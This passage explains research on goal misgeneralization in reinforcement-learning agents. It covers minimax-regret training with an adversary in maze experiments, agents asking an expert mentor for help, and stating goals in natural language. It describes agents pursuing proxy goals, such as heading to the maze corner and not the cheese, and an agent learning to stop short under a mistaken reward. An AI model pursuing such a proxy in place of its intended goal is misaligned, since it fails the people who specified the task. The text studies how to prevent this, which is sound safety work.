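In practice, training alternates between two steps. A program called the "adversary" searches for levels where the current policy's return falls furthest short of the best possible. The policy then trains on these levels until the shortfall shrinks, and the adversary searches for others.

Suppose solving the four-piece puzzle earns 1 and moves carry no penalty. If the agent moves every piece, the adversary can select boards with one piece off target, where the agent's regret is 1. If the agent then learns to solve every board except those with three pieces off target, the adversary can switch to those. The adversary continues until it can't find a board where the agent's regret is substantial.

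The adversary compares the agent's return only with the best possible return on the intended goal, so it doesn't need a description of the proxy. A board's rarity in the original training distribution also doesn't matter, as long as the adversary can find the board.

### Theorem 2

Theorem 1 showed that an agent pursuing a proxy can come within ε of the best average return in training and still fail in deployment. Theorem 2 gives a guarantee for minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve, then

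deployment return ≥ best possible deployment return − ε.

The proof has three steps. The adversary could have selected the deployment levels, so the policy's regret on them can't exceed its largest regret. By assumption, this largest regret is at most ε above the lowest achievable. The lowest achievable is 0, because a policy that observes the whole level can play every level as well as possible. Therefore

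deployment regret ≤ largest regret ≤ 0 + ε.

This argument doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing levels in the original training distribution. A single board with one piece off target rules out an agent that moves every piece, because that agent's regret on the board is 1. An agent that fails only on boards with three pieces off target also has a maximum regret of 1, even if it rarely encounters such boards.

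Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy comes within ε of the best return under every possible distribution of levels, its largest regret must be within ε of the minimum. Other training methods may find such a policy, but it will still satisfy the minimax condition.

The guarantee depends on how close the regret of the adversary's levels comes to the maximum. If it comes only within η, the policy may fall short by as much as ε + η. An adversary that never finds a board where moving every piece fails can have an η of 1, which makes the guarantee worthless.

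The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't observe the whole level. Suppose some boards have two identical doors, only one of which leads out, and the agent gets one try. No policy can reliably do better than tossing a coin, so no policy can have a maximum regret below 0.5. A policy could then have a regret of 0.5 on ordinary boards, where it could have done perfectly, and still meet the minimax condition.

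Training on the levels where the agent gets the lowest return works poorly, because the lowest returns come from unsolvable levels, and the agent learns nothing from these. When the researchers tried this in the maze with cheese in the corner, in most runs about 80 percent of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary levels. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has a regret of 0.

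### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested minimax regret in three 13-by-13 mazes with randomly placed walls. In one, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and reaching the dish ends the episode even if the cheese is elsewhere. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests maze, with 3 keys and 10 chests on ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests on distinguishing levels.

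The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, and also tried 0 and 100 percent. They then tested the agents on 256 levels from the distinguishing type. They compared three ways of choosing training levels:

- Domain randomization, the standard method, draws levels from a fixed distribution.
- Robust prioritized level replay draws levels from the same distribution but stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret, and the agent trains only on stored levels.
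- ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could produce variations on a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best possible return on a level. In some runs, the researchers calculated this value exactly by finding the best route through each maze. This is rarely possible in more complicated environments, so in other runs the adversary used the highest return the agent had earned on that level.

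In the corner maze, domain randomization needed about 10 percent of levels to be distinguishing, while every regret-based method worked at 1 percent and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did best. It was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

Part of the advantage could come from extra computation, since regret-based training in the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes per run instead of 40. But training longer with domain randomization, the standard method, was a poor substitute. In the maze with the dish, domain randomization normally needed about 1 percent of levels to be distinguishing to overcome the proxy. With 0.1 percent, it gradually did so when training continued past 200 million steps. With lower shares, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after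 200 million.

Regret-based training was also less affected than domain randomization by how noticeable the proxy was. In the main experiments, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input encoded each position once, even domain randomization was fairly robust. Adding copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

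### When the adversary failed

All the regret-based methods in the main experiments failed when training included no distinguishing levels, because the adversary had none to select or copy. Most also failed when such levels were rare enough. In a further experiment, ACCEL could move the cheese to a random square or swap the numbers of keys and chests. It produced its own distinguishing levels, and the agents generalized correctly even when the original distribution had none.

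This still required someone to decide which features the program could edit. In the four-piece puzzle, an editor that only moved walls would never produce a board with one piece already on target. The designer must let the relevant feature vary, but doesn't have to guess the exact proxy.

The other main cause of failure was a bad estimate of regret. Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner and has never found the cheese on a particular level. Its highest return there is 0, so the estimated regret is also 0, and the adversary has no incentive to keep the level. If the cheese is 20 steps away and the discount factor is 0.999, the true regret is about 0.98.

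The maze with keys and chests had a similar problem. With only three chests, the agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance, so the adversary tended to underestimate what the agent could have earned. ACCEL, the most capable adversary in these experiments, did well with exact values but was hurt most by bad estimates. When it used them, it did worse than domain randomization and worse than level replay, which had less freedom to follow them.

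### Two assumptions

The method assumes that the agent can train on distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them. This is reasonable for a puzzle with a good simulator, but less so when nobody can reproduce the situations the agent will encounter. The theorem covers only levels that the adversary could have selected, so it doesn't cover levels with the gap on the left if the simulator can't generate them.

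Regret-based training also assumes that the reward is correct on the levels the adversary finds. Designers often check the reward on familiar cases, while the adversary searches for unfamiliar ones. If the reward for a four-piece board were mistakenly given whenever at least three pieces were on target, training could teach the agent to stop at three. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases and suggest developing methods that treat the goal as uncertain there.

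### Asking an expert for help

If no training levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, the agent might still recognise an unfamiliar situation after deployment and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and an expert agent with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins and could ask for the expert's next move at any step. Asking didn't reduce its reward, so the researchers compared methods that asked equally often.

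With five of the methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which move to make. It earned more reward with each of the five than it did alone, even when it rarely asked. But it made most of its requests after it had reached the right-hand wall, and it seldom asked when it came across the coin.

In the four-piece puzzle, for example, an agent that moves every piece in random order gives each piece a probability of 1/4 on its first move. It does the same on a board with one piece off target, so it is no less certain than it was in training. It becomes unsure only after moving all four pieces, when the episode doesn't end as it did in training. By then, it has usually left three pieces off target.

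Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, which learns what training observations look like and flags those that differ. The detector worked better on the agent's internal activations than on the raw image, where the coin takes up very few pixels. But asking for help at random moments did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the five methods based on uncertainty. The researchers suspect random requests work well because many of them come early, before the agent has made a mistake.

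According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2024), a research centre at Berkeley, the paper's answer to whether asking for help can reduce goal misgeneralization is "mostly yes". The expert's advice helped, but the comparison with random requests suggests that the agent was not good at choosing when to ask.

To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two more networks on levels with moved coins to decide when the expert should take over. Both did far better than the other methods. The network that received the image gave control to the expert on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The network that received only the agent's activations did so on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin and 13.4 percent without it, often near ledges. This suggests that the agent's activations did not represent the coin, which is consistent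 with Koch and colleagues' finding that the coin hardly affected their critic's predictions. A designer couldn't use either network as a remedy, because training them requires levels with moved coins, which the designer lacks.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, found similar results when it compared 23 methods in 19 environments. It also let the agent take back control from the expert. Even the most successful methods came first in only 3 environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Networks trained directly on the test levels usually did better when they received the raw observations than when they received only the agent's internal information. The changes the study gives as examples include larger mazes and harder CoinRun levels, which mainly test an agent's skill, so the results are weaker evidence about agents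 with the wrong goal.

### Stating the goal in language

A designer can also try to clarify the intended goal by describing it in words. In the master's thesis *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, Starace (2023) explored agents that receive a written instruction, such as "go to the key", along with their observations. Starace argues that a reward specifies a task only coarsely, because several tasks can fit the same reward, and that language can convey more of what the designer means.

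An instruction can't prevent a proxy if the agent can ignore the instruction and still earn the full reward, as it can when every four-piece board comes with the words "put every piece on its target". Varying the instruction may not be enough either. When all four pieces start off target, "put every piece on its target" and "move every piece once" require the same moves, so the agent can't learn the difference from the reward. It would have to learn what the words mean from other tasks or from text and then apply that knowledge to the puzzle.

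*STEVE-1* (2023) presents a Minecraft agent that follows text and video instructions, and describes some of its mistakes. When the researchers showed the agent a video of someone punching a cow, it sometimes ran to the nearest animal and punched that instead. When told to look up and punch a tree, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched the air. A version trained on more data walked to a tree first. The researchers took this as a sign that such mistakes become less common with scale, but they called for closer measurement.

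A substitute can be useful when the agent can't do what it was asked, for example if there is no cow nearby. To find out whether the agent has misunderstood the instruction, a tester would need to put a cow within reach and another animal closer.
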